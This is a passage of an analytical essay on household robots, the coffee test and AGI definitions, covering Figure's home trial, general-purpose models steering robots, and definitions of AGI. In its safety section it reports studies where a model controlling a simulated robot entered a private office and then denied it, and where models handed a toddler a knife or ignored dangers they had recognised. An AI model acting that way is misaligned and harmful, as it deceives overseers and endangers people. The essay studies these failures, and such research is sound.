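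| Making a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure gives the lower total as 9% in its text, but as Park points out, the counts in its chart come to about 8.3%. The evaluation was blind, according to a Chinese report, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). In a blind evaluation, the people judging an attempt normally don't know which model is controlling the robot, so they can't favour the new one.

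The two models had the same design and the same training on the three chores. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's large collection of videos of people at work. The rise from 8% to 56% is therefore strong evidence that a robot can learn something useful about housework by watching people, much as Wozniak said it would have to.

The 56% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way from chance alone. The true margin is probably wider, because repeated attempts in the same home (14 on average) are less informative than the same number in different homes. The choice of homes also matters. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial and its critics, says they looked a lot like 30 well-lit show homes, though it still considers the result impressive.

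### What the robot had already learned

"Zero-shot" here means that the objects and homes were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained it on each of the three chores elsewhere. Figure made a separate final version of the model for each chore. All three versions started from the same base and did not change during the trial.

Figure's *Introducing Index* says the company trained the base model on videos from people it pays to film themselves through an app, at home or at work. The videos show tasks ranging from folding laundry to changing a car's oil, and every 1,000 hours contains 373 different tasks in 116 places. 爱范儿 adds that none of the three test chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index training data.

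The app was taking in 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. If 1.9% of one day's uploads showed people making beds, that would be about 820 hours of bed-making, twice the length of π0.5's recordings from its own kind of robot. Figure discards some of the uploads, and a robot learns less from an hour of video of a person's hands than from an hour of its own movements. Even so, the base model may have been trained on far more bed-making than any human has ever seen.

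Helix 2.5 was trained from random weights on Index alone, Park reports, whereas π0.5 and Helix 02 both started from a vision-language model trained on web data. This difference affects what housework can tell us about general intelligence, because a robot built on a vision-language model might owe some of its success to broad knowledge, and an observer could take the success as a sign of that knowledge. Helix 2.5 managed 56% without web training, so a robot evidently doesn't need such training to make a stranger's bed.

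### What 56% means in practice

Suppose a household gives the robot ten chores a day, each with a 56% chance of success whatever happens to the others. On average it completes between five and six of them. The chance that it completes all ten is

0.56^10 ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%, which is roughly one day in 330. To get through all ten on nine days out of ten, it would need a success rate of about 99% per chore.

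The chores would not be independent, since a cramped house probably makes all of them harder. If the robot succeeded 76% of the time in half of homes and 36% in the other half, its average would still be 56%, but its chance of ten successes in a row in a random home would be about 3%. That is ten times higher than if the chores were independent, but still far too low for anyone who wants to leave the robot alone.

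The all-or-nothing scoring makes the robot look clumsier than it is. To collect all 14 toys 40% of the time, it must handle each toy correctly about 94% of the time, assuming that success with one toy doesn't affect the others. The same reasoning gives about 89% for each towel. Many parents would be happy with a robot that put away 13 toys out of 14, as long as it didn't damage the last one.

极客公园 describes criticisms of the result from two people in the industry. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work takes both generalization and reliability, and that the robot failed almost half the time. Sunday reports that its own model, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. The two success rates are not directly comparable, because each Sunday attempt involved one garment and each Figure attempt involved four towels and a basket. At Sunday's rate, four garments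 in a row would succeed about 96% of the time, still well above Figure's 62%. Differences in the fabrics, the rooms and the standard of folding could account for some of the remaining gap.

Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, went further and said the figures prove that this kind of learning by imitation does not generalize at all. For Ensslen, a system generalizes if it works in a new place every time. This mixes up two things that a comparison can separate:

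transfer gap = success rate in familiar homes − success rate in unfamiliar homes

A 56% success rate in new homes shows poor transfer if the robot succeeds 99% of the time in the home where it was trained, but very good transfer if it succeeds only 58% of the time there. In the second case, the robot just isn't good at the chore. Figure's robot seems closer to the second case. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single site with data from that site, and used half as much chore-specific data. Because the two models were built differently, the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the gap between trained and new homes. It still counts against Ensslen's conclusion, but Zhao's complaint about reliability holds.

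Figure expects more data to fix the failures. It trained four models on growing portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, and found that each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. Extrapolating from the first three models gave the fourth's error almost exactly. For finished chores in the 30 homes, however, Figure has published only two results, one with Index and one without, which are too few to predict whether the next doubling would raise the success rate to 60% or 90%. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, notes that Figure itself doesn't consider general humanoid robotics solved.

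### One demonstration, and a cup of coffee

Every chore in Figure's home trial was one the robot had practised. The company Generalist has come closer to a robot that can do unpractised chores with GEN-1.5, a model from August 2026 that attempts a short task after a single demonstration. This would raise its score under Chollet's formula, since one demonstration is much less experience than several hundred.

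How impressive GEN-1.5's result is depends on what the model learned beforehand. If its earlier training included thousands of similar movements, the demonstration may only show which of them to use, just as someone who can already use a screwdriver may only need to see which screw to turn. Short tasks also leave out most of what Kirsh thought required concepts, such as counting the guests before making the tea, and a model can attempt a task without doing it reliably. GEN-1.5 therefore reaches the level of new tasks, but only for short ones and with some help.

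The Edinburgh coffee robot, an arm with seven joints, comes closer to Wozniak's original idea. The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) describes how it interprets a spoken request, examines its surroundings and searches the kitchen for a mug, working out how to open drawers with mechanisms it has never encountered. It then mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle, and it can adapt if somebody moves the mug halfway through.

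Opening an unfamiliar drawer is an impressive case of transfer to new objects, because the robot can't tell from the outside whether to pull, slide or press. But the robot did only part of what Adams and colleagues asked for. It was an arm, so it didn't ring a stranger's doorbell or carry the cup to another room. With instant coffee, it didn't have to work an unfamiliar coffee machine, and with a set ratio of coffee to water, it didn't have to find out how the householder likes it. A robot could do all of this well and still fail the first step of the full coffee test, which is getting into the house.

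### What robots do for a living

A company that sells a robot's work has to get it right almost every time, so commercial use is a useful check on demonstrations. Epoch AI published a review of the field in February 2026. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, graded 14 tasks by how far robots had got with them on their own, without a remote operator or a fixed script:

| Stage | Industry | Home | Navigation |
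|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | None |
| Severe limits, even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | None |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a belt | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
| Pilot deployment | None | None | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
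| Full commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse | None | Inspecting things underwater |

No household task on the list was in use outside the laboratory. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers sell in huge numbers, but each does one narrow job. Navigation is further along partly because it requires less precision. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

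Rivière and Denain found that transfer is rarely demonstrated, and they advise that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed." In one of their examples, a robot unlocked a door with a key. It turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on that particular lock. A viewer who saw only the video would probably think it could open other doors.

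Warehouse designers do part of the work that a household robot would have to do itself. Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm, picks thousands of kinds of items from storage shelves, including books and easily crushed bags of sweets, at close to human speed. This is real transfer to new objects. But the arm hardly moves around, no people enter its area, and it calls for a person when it can't pick an item. Once an employee has brought Boston Dynamics' Stretch to the right container, it unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99% reliable.

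Towels allow an even closer comparison, because robots have folded them both for businesses and in strangers' homes. DYNA Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. In Figure's trial, the robot got roughly 89% of individual towels right, assuming independence as above. The commercial robots didn't have to cope with a different house every few hours, and their towels were uniform, which removes a good part of the difficulty. The companies' robots and standards differ too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the setting. DYNA's robot has also folded in an office lobby, a parking lot and a conference hall, so its skill isn't tied to one room.

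BMW also modified a factory for humanoid robots. Salvador reports that an earlier Figure model spent ten months at the company's South Carolina plant in 2025, where it moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding. BMW added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage. Households are unlikely to make changes on that scale for a robot that does housework.

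Companies that sell household robots can have people help with chores the robots can't yet do alone. In October 2026, 1X was taking orders for its home robot NEO at $20,000 or $499 a month. 1X promises basic autonomy, and for harder chores the owner can book a remote expert to supervise the robot. Making coffee with an expert's help is useful to the household, but it may show very little about what NEO can do on its own. Anyone who claims that a robot passed a household test should therefore disclose who else was involved.

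Figure's September trial has made part of Epoch AI's review out of date. In February, Figure's demonstrations of tidying and towel-folding seemed to come from controlled rooms, and only Physical Intelligence had convincingly shown bedroom tidying in new homes. Counts from 30 homes, including failures, are now available. The robot did no cooking, washing up, plant watering or trash collection in the trial. The trial was also not a deployment, because no customer depended on the result. Rivière and Denain guessed that a home robot would find a large market at around $20,000 if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability, and 56% is well below that.

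Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reported in April that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford University's AI Index. This is consistent with Figure's 56% success rate, because Figure picked three chores and trained its robot for each of them. A success rate for "household tasks" means little without a list of the tasks, as Majumdar argued about generality as a whole.

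### Competence in homes and outside them

Here is how far each of these systems got:

| System | Widest transfer shown | What stayed the same or came from training |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | New objects | The workplace and the task |
| Edinburgh robot | New objects | The task and the recipe |
| DYNA's towel folder | New places | The task |
| π0.5 | New homes | The kinds of chore |
| Helix 2.5 | New homes | Three chores, with a separate final version for each |
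| GEN-1.5 | New tasks | The task is short, and a demonstration comes first |

To have situated general intelligence, a household robot has to work in many different houses and do many different chores. Helix 2.5 can work in many houses but can do only a narrow range of chores. In people the two abilities go together, so a human cleaner who could make beds in any house in the city but needed retraining before wiping a table would seem very strange. Robots have made progress sooner in handling new houses than in handling new chores. They therefore have only part of even situated general intelligence, although the results from the 30 homes are the best evidence so far that a robot can have some of it.

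The trial also gives a rough estimate of how often a system without abstract general intelligence would pass, which is needed for the coffee test's probability calculation. Nobody has suggested that Helix 2.5 has abstract general intelligence, and it made the bed in 67% of attempts. Suppose a company with similar methods presents a new robot, and we give it a 10% chance of having abstract general intelligence. If it makes a stranger's bed, that chance rises to only about 14%, even if every robot with abstract general intelligence would succeed. The full coffee test is harder than making a bed, so passing it would be stronger evidence.

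None of these trials could have found competence in a non-physical domain, because none of them tested for it. Figure measured performance on tasks involving toys, towels and beds. A model that outputs only joint movements cannot answer a question about contract law, so neither its lack of an answer nor its success at making beds shows whether it knows anything about the subject. One could add a general-purpose model to supervise the robot, as Anthropic has tried, but any legal knowledge would then come from that model and not from training on housework.

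Physical Intelligence removed the web data from π0.5's training and measured how much worse the robot became at chores. An experimenter could test the reverse effect by training one of two copies of the same vision-language model on housework, then giving both the same problems in mathematics, law and planning. If the copy trained on housework did better, that would be the first good reason to think that a robot's skill at housework is evidence of its abilities elsewhere. It might instead do worse, if learning chores took up capacity the model needed for mathematics, as Goldfeder and colleagues would predict.

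## General-purpose models put in charge of a robot

Nobody has yet shown that teaching a robot to make beds helps it with algebra. Transfer in the opposite direction is easier to study, because experimenters can connect an existing general-purpose model to a robot. A vision-language model has learned about kitchens from text and pictures but has never worked in one. If it can use a robot to do chores in an unfamiliar kitchen, then abilities learned outside the home carry over to housework. Such experiments also help show how much a failed coffee test should count. That depends on how often generally intelligent systems would pass, and the broadest models of 2026 are the closest available stand-ins for those systems.

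When one of these models fails, there are two main explanations. It may choose the right actions and lack only the motor control to carry them out, such as the right grip or arm angle. Or perceiving a particular place, including which door leads to the kitchen and what is behind the milk, may be a separate ability that a model can't learn from reading. One way to distinguish between these explanations is to have a person carry out the model's instructions.

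### Making coffee with human hands

In late 2025, a Londoner tried making coffee at home under the direction of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, after a Reddit commenter wrote that robots still couldn't go into a new house and do this. The Londoner acted as the robot's body, sending Claude photos from a phone and following its instructions. Since a person can open doors and hold a mug, most of the mistakes had to come from something other than motor control.

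Claude made many mistakes. It had trouble finding the kitchen. It mistook a blue Thermos mug for a black French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee, although a jar of instant coffee stood beside it. It never asked to see the counter with the kettle, so it used a saucepan. Then it got the pan's position on the stove wrong, and the Londoner gave up and moved the pan to the lit burner. The coffee did get made, but only with help that a robot would not have given.

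A reader counted three mistakes that Claude could not have recovered from without that help. The reader guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee with milk and sugar in an unfamiliar house, which works out at one failure for every 2.3 minutes of human work. If failures come at a constant rate, the chance of getting through a task that takes a person t minutes is

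e^(−t/2.3)

which falls to 50% at about 1.6 minutes. One run can't pin this number down, and the reader's 95% range went from 33 seconds to eight minutes. It does make a much higher figure unlikely. If Claude could get through 20-minute tasks half the time, three failures in seven minutes would happen about once in 500 tries.

The Londoner thought the main weakness was a lack of exploration. Claude tended to choose doors and pots it had already seen instead of looking for better ones. This was partly due to the set-up, because Claude had to ask for every photo, while a person can explore a room by turning their head. A human adviser would have struggled too. Another reader, who sometimes supports industrial equipment remotely, recalled taking 20 minutes to discover that a network cable was missing.

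Other people repeated the experiment in their own kitchens with other models. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes in a smaller and tidier flat. GPT-5.5 took six minutes and omitted only the instruction to open the kettle before filling it. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both newer Anthropic models than Sonnet 4.5, failed badly. One of them told the owner to press the wrong button on an espresso machine, then suggested that the machine was broken. These anecdotes can't rank the models because the homes differed, but they show that a general-purpose model can sometimes direct the whole job in a home it has never seen.

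The experiment overstates the models' ability in one respect, because a person does the seeing as well as the physical work. Someone told to "pick up the mug" can see exactly where it is, whereas a robot arm must be given the mug's position to within about a centimetre.

### Choosing from a menu of skills

A robot can get some of this help from ready-made motor skills. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in April 2022. SayCan used a language model to break a chore into steps. To clean up a spill, for example, the robot should first get a rag, and the model could use its general knowledge to determine that a placemat would be a poor substitute. Other software had to produce the movements, which turned out to be harder.

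Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, a project at Stanford and Caltech, gave the planning job to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September. Humanoid robots often have three layers of control: a vision-language model that plans, a vision-language-action model that turns the plan into commands, and a fast controller that coordinates the body. HomeBody drops the middle layer and lets Astra call skills directly. On a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, it works like this:

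1. The robot explores the kitchen. Astra chooses where to go and look, and the robot records video, laser scans and its own joint positions.
2. Astra uses the recordings to build a three-dimensional copy of the room in a simulator. With the stored images, this copy acts as a memory of things that are out of view.
3. A person asks for something in ordinary words.
4. Astra picks a skill and a target for it. The skills are walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of an open drawer.
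5. The skill's own software carries out the movement, retries if it goes slightly wrong, and reports the outcome.
6. Astra chooses the next skill, or changes the plan if the last one failed.

The robot did two chores in a kitchen it had not seen before. In one, it gathered the coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away cartons of milk and orange juice that had gone bad. In the other, a person said they had forgotten their medicine. The medicine was out of sight, so Astra used the stored images to work out which drawer to open. The robot handed over the medicine and then threw out a bad carton.

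| Part of the job | What supplies the competence |
|---|---|
| Understanding the request and ordering the steps | Astra |
| Recalling where the medicine is | Astra, with the stored images and the copy of the room |
| Measuring the room | The laser scanner and mapping software |
| Following a route, grasping, hooking a drawer handle and walking backward to open it | The skill library |

The two demonstrations favour the view that only motor control was missing. With the movements handled for it, a general-purpose model did chores with many steps in a kitchen it hadn't been trained on. It also learned the layout on the spot, which a robot with a fixed policy such as Helix 2.5 does not do. The demonstrations show that this arrangement can work, but two are too few to tell how often it does.

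The skill library also limits what the robot can do. None of the skills pours water or presses a button, so Astra could have the robot collect the coffee bags but not make the coffee. Somebody would have to add those skills, and Adams and colleagues expected hand-built solutions to fail because coffee machines and kitchens vary so much.

A menu of movements also doesn't always help. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a small test with a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. When Astra steered the arms using what it saw, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at selecting objects, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When it had to choose predefined motions using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier version of the task. The text descriptions probably left out much of what a camera shows. In HomeBody, by contrast,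 Astra picks out objects in the robot's own camera image.

### Steering the arms directly

Before Astra, general-purpose models could barely control a robot without a skill library or a trained policy. In July 2026, Anthropic found that leading models completed at most 5.5% of a set of simulated tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then ran Astra on all 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot at a table (*An Unexpected Robot Policy*, 2026).

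On each turn, Astra received the instruction, pictures from three cameras and the positions of the arms. It answered with a target position in metres, an angle and an opening width for one or both grippers. Ordinary geometric software worked out the joint movements, and the next message gave the distance by which the gripper had missed. Astra had no depth sensor, so it judged distances from the pictures. It had up to 100 turns for each attempt and made 50 attempts at each task.

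Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts. It averaged 22.5% over the benchmark's five categories, ahead of all 40 trained robot policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those policies, DM0.5, averaged 19.3%, and π0.5 averaged 6.9%.

| Category | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
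| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead over the trained policies depends on the open-ended category. Without it, DM0.5 would be ahead, by about 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra did beat the trained policies on average, but that result is misleading about most kinds of task. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the trained policies did not get.

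The results for single tasks show the split even more clearly. Astra succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task that involved solving an equation, while no trained policy succeeded at all. It poured liquid into a cup in 4% of attempts, against 42% for the best trained policy, which suggests it would struggle to make coffee. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, Zhang and colleagues recorded Astra choosing the correct tile, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts. The best trained policy completed it 90% of the time.

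General ability in text doesn't fully explain Astra's score. GPT-5.5, also a broad and capable model, got 0.9% with the same controls, and DeepSeek-Flash got 1.9% in a shorter test. Williams links Astra's success to a jump in spatial reasoning, which OpenAI had advertised with 3D models of a house and a car transmission. Outsiders don't know everything that went into Astra's training, so it may have had more practice at spatial problems, or even at robotics, than they would expect of a "general-purpose" model.

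Astra can also correct itself during an attempt. Zhang and colleagues took eight pick-up problems that it had solved and interfered with the controls or the cameras. It still solved all eight with the camera pictures upside down, six with them mirrored, and four with the coordinate axes reversed. In one attempt with reversed axes, it wrote that it had forward and backward the wrong way round, then succeeded. Eight problems are very few, but the results roughly match Yudkowsky's prediction that wrong expectations would slow down a mind in an octopus's body without necessarily stopping it.

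Other teams soon reported wider leads for Astra. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested it on 16 simulated tasks that require memory, such as counting or keeping track of hidden objects. Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts, or 92%, against 61% for the best trained policy on the leaderboard. People scored 90.5%, but they used different controls. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite an NVIDIA study by Yang, Khetan and Zhang, *Astranomy*, as another case in which Astra beat the best vision-language-action models at manipulation. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that Jim Fan, who directs robotics at NVIDIA, said the team's scores on all its benchmarks rose to about 99% overnight when it switched its robot software to Astra. That figure reflects both Astra and the team's software, so it is hard to say how much of the success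 was due to Astra.

### What extra time and demonstrations add

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports an attempt to find the upper limit of Astra's ability on 12 benchmarks. Before each test, Astra studied recordings of successful attempts and wrote itself notes, reference movements and small programs. It also had up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under these conditions, Astra succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on RoboDojo.

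Most of that improvement came from the extra steps, which roughly tripled the success rate. Precision tasks gained the most. So Astra's poor precision is partly due to needing many tries, since it often detects that a grasp has failed and tries again. Retrying in a simulator takes only time and money, but in a kitchen the first failed grasp may break the cup. The team also found that on real robots it could no longer raise the success rate by adding steps.

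On four humanoid-robot tasks that resembled the recordings, the notes and reference movements raised success from 70.8% to 90.8%. They helped less as the tasks moved away from what the recordings covered. Zhang and colleagues had found that a single demonstration lowered Astra's success rate, from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration was in pictures and to 12.9% when it was in text. Astra may have copied positions from the demonstration, in which the objects lay elsewhere. The two experiments differ in how much Astra could study and prepare, so they don't contradict each other. But a robot in a stranger's house has no recordings of that house, so it will probably perform closer to how Astra does without them.

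Of the 12 benchmarks, Astra had its lowest success rates on the one for long household activities and one for long navigation tasks. The team also built a more realistic test, with no demonstrations and a clock that kept running while Astra reasoned. In that test, Astra would focus on the current step and lose track of changes it had made, for instance by leaving a refrigerator open. It also had trouble working out how unfamiliar mechanisms worked, and sometimes the scene had changed by the time it acted.

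A trained policy can make up for some of Astra's clumsiness. The joint team got better results when π0.5 proposed movements and Astra reviewed them before the robot acted, although frequent reviews were expensive. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robot company Galbot, reports that the same pair of models succeeded on 48% of attempts at selected RoboDojo tasks and 38.7% on a benchmark of household tasks that require moving around. In Galbot's indoor navigation tests, Astra followed route instructions successfully in 92% of attempts and found a requested object in 82%, although it made long detours while searching.

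Testing on real robots carries risks that don't show up in simulation. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware tests because Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Astra is also slow because it pauses for seconds at a time to work out the next movement. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that it was "not very useful" at present, even though its abilities had shocked people in the field. In Toloka's test, a single attempt to pick up one object cost about $5.

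### Good behaviour in text and in a simulated room

A robot has to complete its chores without hurting anyone. In a December 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude models behaved much worse when they controlled a simulated robot than when they read about the same situations. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 went into a private office and later denied it in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had been there.

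Brooks's complaint about early planning programs helps to explain the gap. Whoever writes a scenario about a toddler and a knife has already picked out the two facts that matter, while a model in a room has to find them among everything else in view. This explanation fits the knife runs well but the office runs less well, because a model that suspects it entered the office has perceived enough to say so. The failure in the office runs was partly one of honesty, even though the same models are nearly always honest in text.

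Bhamidipaty and colleagues caution that their results don't reflect real-world rates. With 100 runs, the true rate for the knife could be anywhere from about 22% to 40%, and that range applies only to that scenario with that simulated robot. The evidence does support their narrower conclusion that a model can look much safer in text-only tests than it is when controlling a robot.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) found a similar gap with models from several families. It uses 91 dangerous scenes on a simulated tabletop, such as one in which a cat sits in the path of a microwave door the robot is told to close. Ten of the twelve general-purpose models identified the risk in more than 87% of the dangerous cases when asked directly whether the instruction was risky. Only two refused in more than 70% of attempts when they controlled the robot. Harm was most common when the danger appeared in the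 picture but not in the instruction.

In about half of the harmful attempts, the model never mentioned the danger or the potential victim, and may not have noticed them. In the other half, it mentioned at least one of them but still caused harm, which neither poor motor control nor poor vision explains. These models could often recognise the danger when asked about it, but they didn't reliably use that knowledge while doing a chore.

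The trained vision-language-action models in the same test almost never refused. They did little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks, and extra training that made them more capable also made them more harmful. Broad knowledge may therefore give a general-purpose model an advantage in a home, since it can at least recognise that closing the door would hurt the cat.

### Is only motor control missing?

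For short tasks at a table, motor control seems to be the main limitation. Astra could choose the correct mahjong tile and still fail to complete the task, and adding π0.5 improved its results. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra controlled a real pair of arms through software it had written itself. The researchers also judged it a capable planner limited mainly by physical execution. On this reading, better hands and faster models should allow general-purpose models to do kitchen work fairly soon.

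That interpretation works less well for a whole house. Sonnet 4.5 mistook cocoa for coffee even though it had human hands to work with. That mistake, like leaving the refrigerator open, comes from not seeing or not keeping track of what is in one particular place, rather than from poor grip.

The most useful comparison is between two tests of GPT-5.5. It got a cup of coffee in six minutes, with one slip, by directing a person, but it succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts when it had to steer a pair of robot arms in RoboDojo. The tasks were different and the coffee test was a single run, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, motor control is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because geometric software calculated the joint movements in RoboDojo. GPT-5.5 had to specify where the gripper should go, which requires judging positions from a picture. Naming the objects in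 a kitchen and locating them precisely seem to be different abilities, and people do the second without noticing, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

Perceiving a place is a separate competence from handling text, since a model can be excellent with text and still lack it. But practice in homes does not seem to be the only way to learn it. Astra improved enormously on GPT-5.5, and Gemini 3 Pro could direct the coffee-making where Sonnet 4.5 had struggled, apparently without either of them training in anything like those homes or tasks. This argument gets weaker if OpenAI turns out to have trained Astra heavily on robot data.

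Trained household robots and general-purpose models currently fail in nearly opposite ways. Helix 2.5 can make a stranger's bed but has practised only three chores. Astra can make sense of almost any request, but if the task involves handling water, it will probably spill it. Someone who sees only the spill could badly underestimate what Astra can do elsewhere.

If a system has a 10% chance of being general, and 80% of general systems and 1% of the others would pass the coffee test, then failing the test lowers that chance to about 2%. If clumsy arms and slow reasoning let only 20% of general systems pass, failing lowers it only to about 8%. The record of general-purpose models so far is closer to the second case, so failing to make coffee in 2026 is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence in the abstract sense.

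## Physical tasks in AGI definitions and forecasts

A system that can't make coffee may still have general intelligence in the abstract sense, but whether it counts as an AGI depends on the definition. The earliest definition seems to call for physical work. In a 1997 article about military technology, Mark Gubrud described AGI partly as AI that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to this article and adds that Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised it with an emphasis on machines that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can do, a definition that doesn't require a robot.

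### Definitions that leave the body out

Morris and colleagues, including Legg, grade AI systems on performance (how well they do compared with skilled adults) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do). A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive (non-physical) tasks. In their view, the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not required for AGI.

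"Levels of AGI" points out that most definitions already focus on non-physical tasks and that robots lag behind other AI. The lag is a strange reason to leave physical tasks out, since a task doesn't become unimportant because machines are bad at it. The paper has a better argument in its principle that an AGI should be judged by what it can do, whatever process produced the ability. Perhaps a system must act in the physical world to learn enough about it. Developers would then have to give their systems bodies, but the definition needn't mention bodies, because they would be part of how the system gained its abilities.

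*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out physical tasks. It defines AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on mental tests. The list has ten domains, worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and mental speed. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, scored 57%, compared with the 100% required for AGI.

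Hendrycks and colleagues omitted movement and touch because they wanted to test the mind itself and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The theory they used didn't require this omission. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities from the same tradition, and the list includes touch, the sense of one's own movement, and physical coordination.

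The line between the mind and the actuators is also hard to draw. The ten domains cover how natural a system's voice sounds and how quickly and accurately it moves a mouse pointer, but not whether it knows how hard to grip an egg. They do cover much of the coffee test. A robot that gets lost on the way to the kitchen has poor spatial memory, and one that forgets how the householder takes coffee fails at long-term memory storage, a domain in which GPT-5 scored zero.

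With a threshold of 100%, one extra domain can decide whether a system is an AGI. A system with full marks in all ten current domains and no physical ability scores 100%. It would score 91% (10/11) if we added one physical domain of equal weight, and 77% (10/13) if we added touch, sense of movement and coordination separately. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to simple averages of this kind, arguing that human intelligence means adequate ability in every domain and that an extreme weakness in one usually does serious harm. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, is one way to apply that idea. If a physical domain were included, it would give the system with no physical ability a zero, but it would also give GPT-5 a zero for its memory alone.

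*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the theory's success with people can't show that adapted tests measure the same property in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose the equal weights for their AGI score themselves, rather than taking them from the theory. So the 57% score looks more precise than it is, whether or not AGI should include physical tasks.

### OpenAI's "economically valuable work"

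OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". An advantage of this kind of definition is that it uses an existing measure, what people pay for work. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, but on a plain reading it does, since cleaning and cooking have economic value. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company shut its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, though, because a company can close a division without changing its charter.

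How much work counts as "most" matters more. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, and that the tasks they can perform take up 34% of working hours. If the three-quarters is also a share of hours, all physical work takes up about 45% of working hours and non-physical work about 55%. An AI without a body could therefore outperform people at most work, but only if it outperformed them at more than nine-tenths of non-physical work (50/55 is 0.91). Counting wages instead of hours would lower this threshold somewhat, because the jobs most exposed to robots pay less.

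OpenAI's use of "outperform" may or may not include being cheaper. If it does, robots will contribute almost nothing to AGI for a long time. Anthropic finds that robots can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices kept falling as they have in the past. Morris and colleagues would ignore price, because they think a system should count as an AGI once it can do the tasks, even if law, ethics or public opinion keeps anyone from using it.

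### Definitions and theories that require a body

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants an AGI to be as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person, and in 2022 he proposed five tasks to test this. Four involve films, novels, programming and mathematical proofs. The fifth is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which is a harder version of the coffee test. He presumably included it for breadth, since a mind that can handle novels but not kitchens is less flexible than a human one. Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which doesn't require an AGI to cook.

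Other people hold that AGI cannot emerge without a body, usually because they think a mind develops by acting on its surroundings and dealing with the results. Chollet's 2017 essay and Brooks's early work give different versions of this reason. It is a claim about what causes general intelligence, not about what "AGI" means. Someone who believes it can accept the ten domains as a test, but should then predict that no system without a body will ever score 100%. A system that did would refute the theory, whereas no experiment could refute someone who includes physical tasks in the definition of AGI.

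| Definition | Must the system act physically? |
|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Apparently, for some industrial and military work |
| Legg and Goertzel | No |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Unclear |
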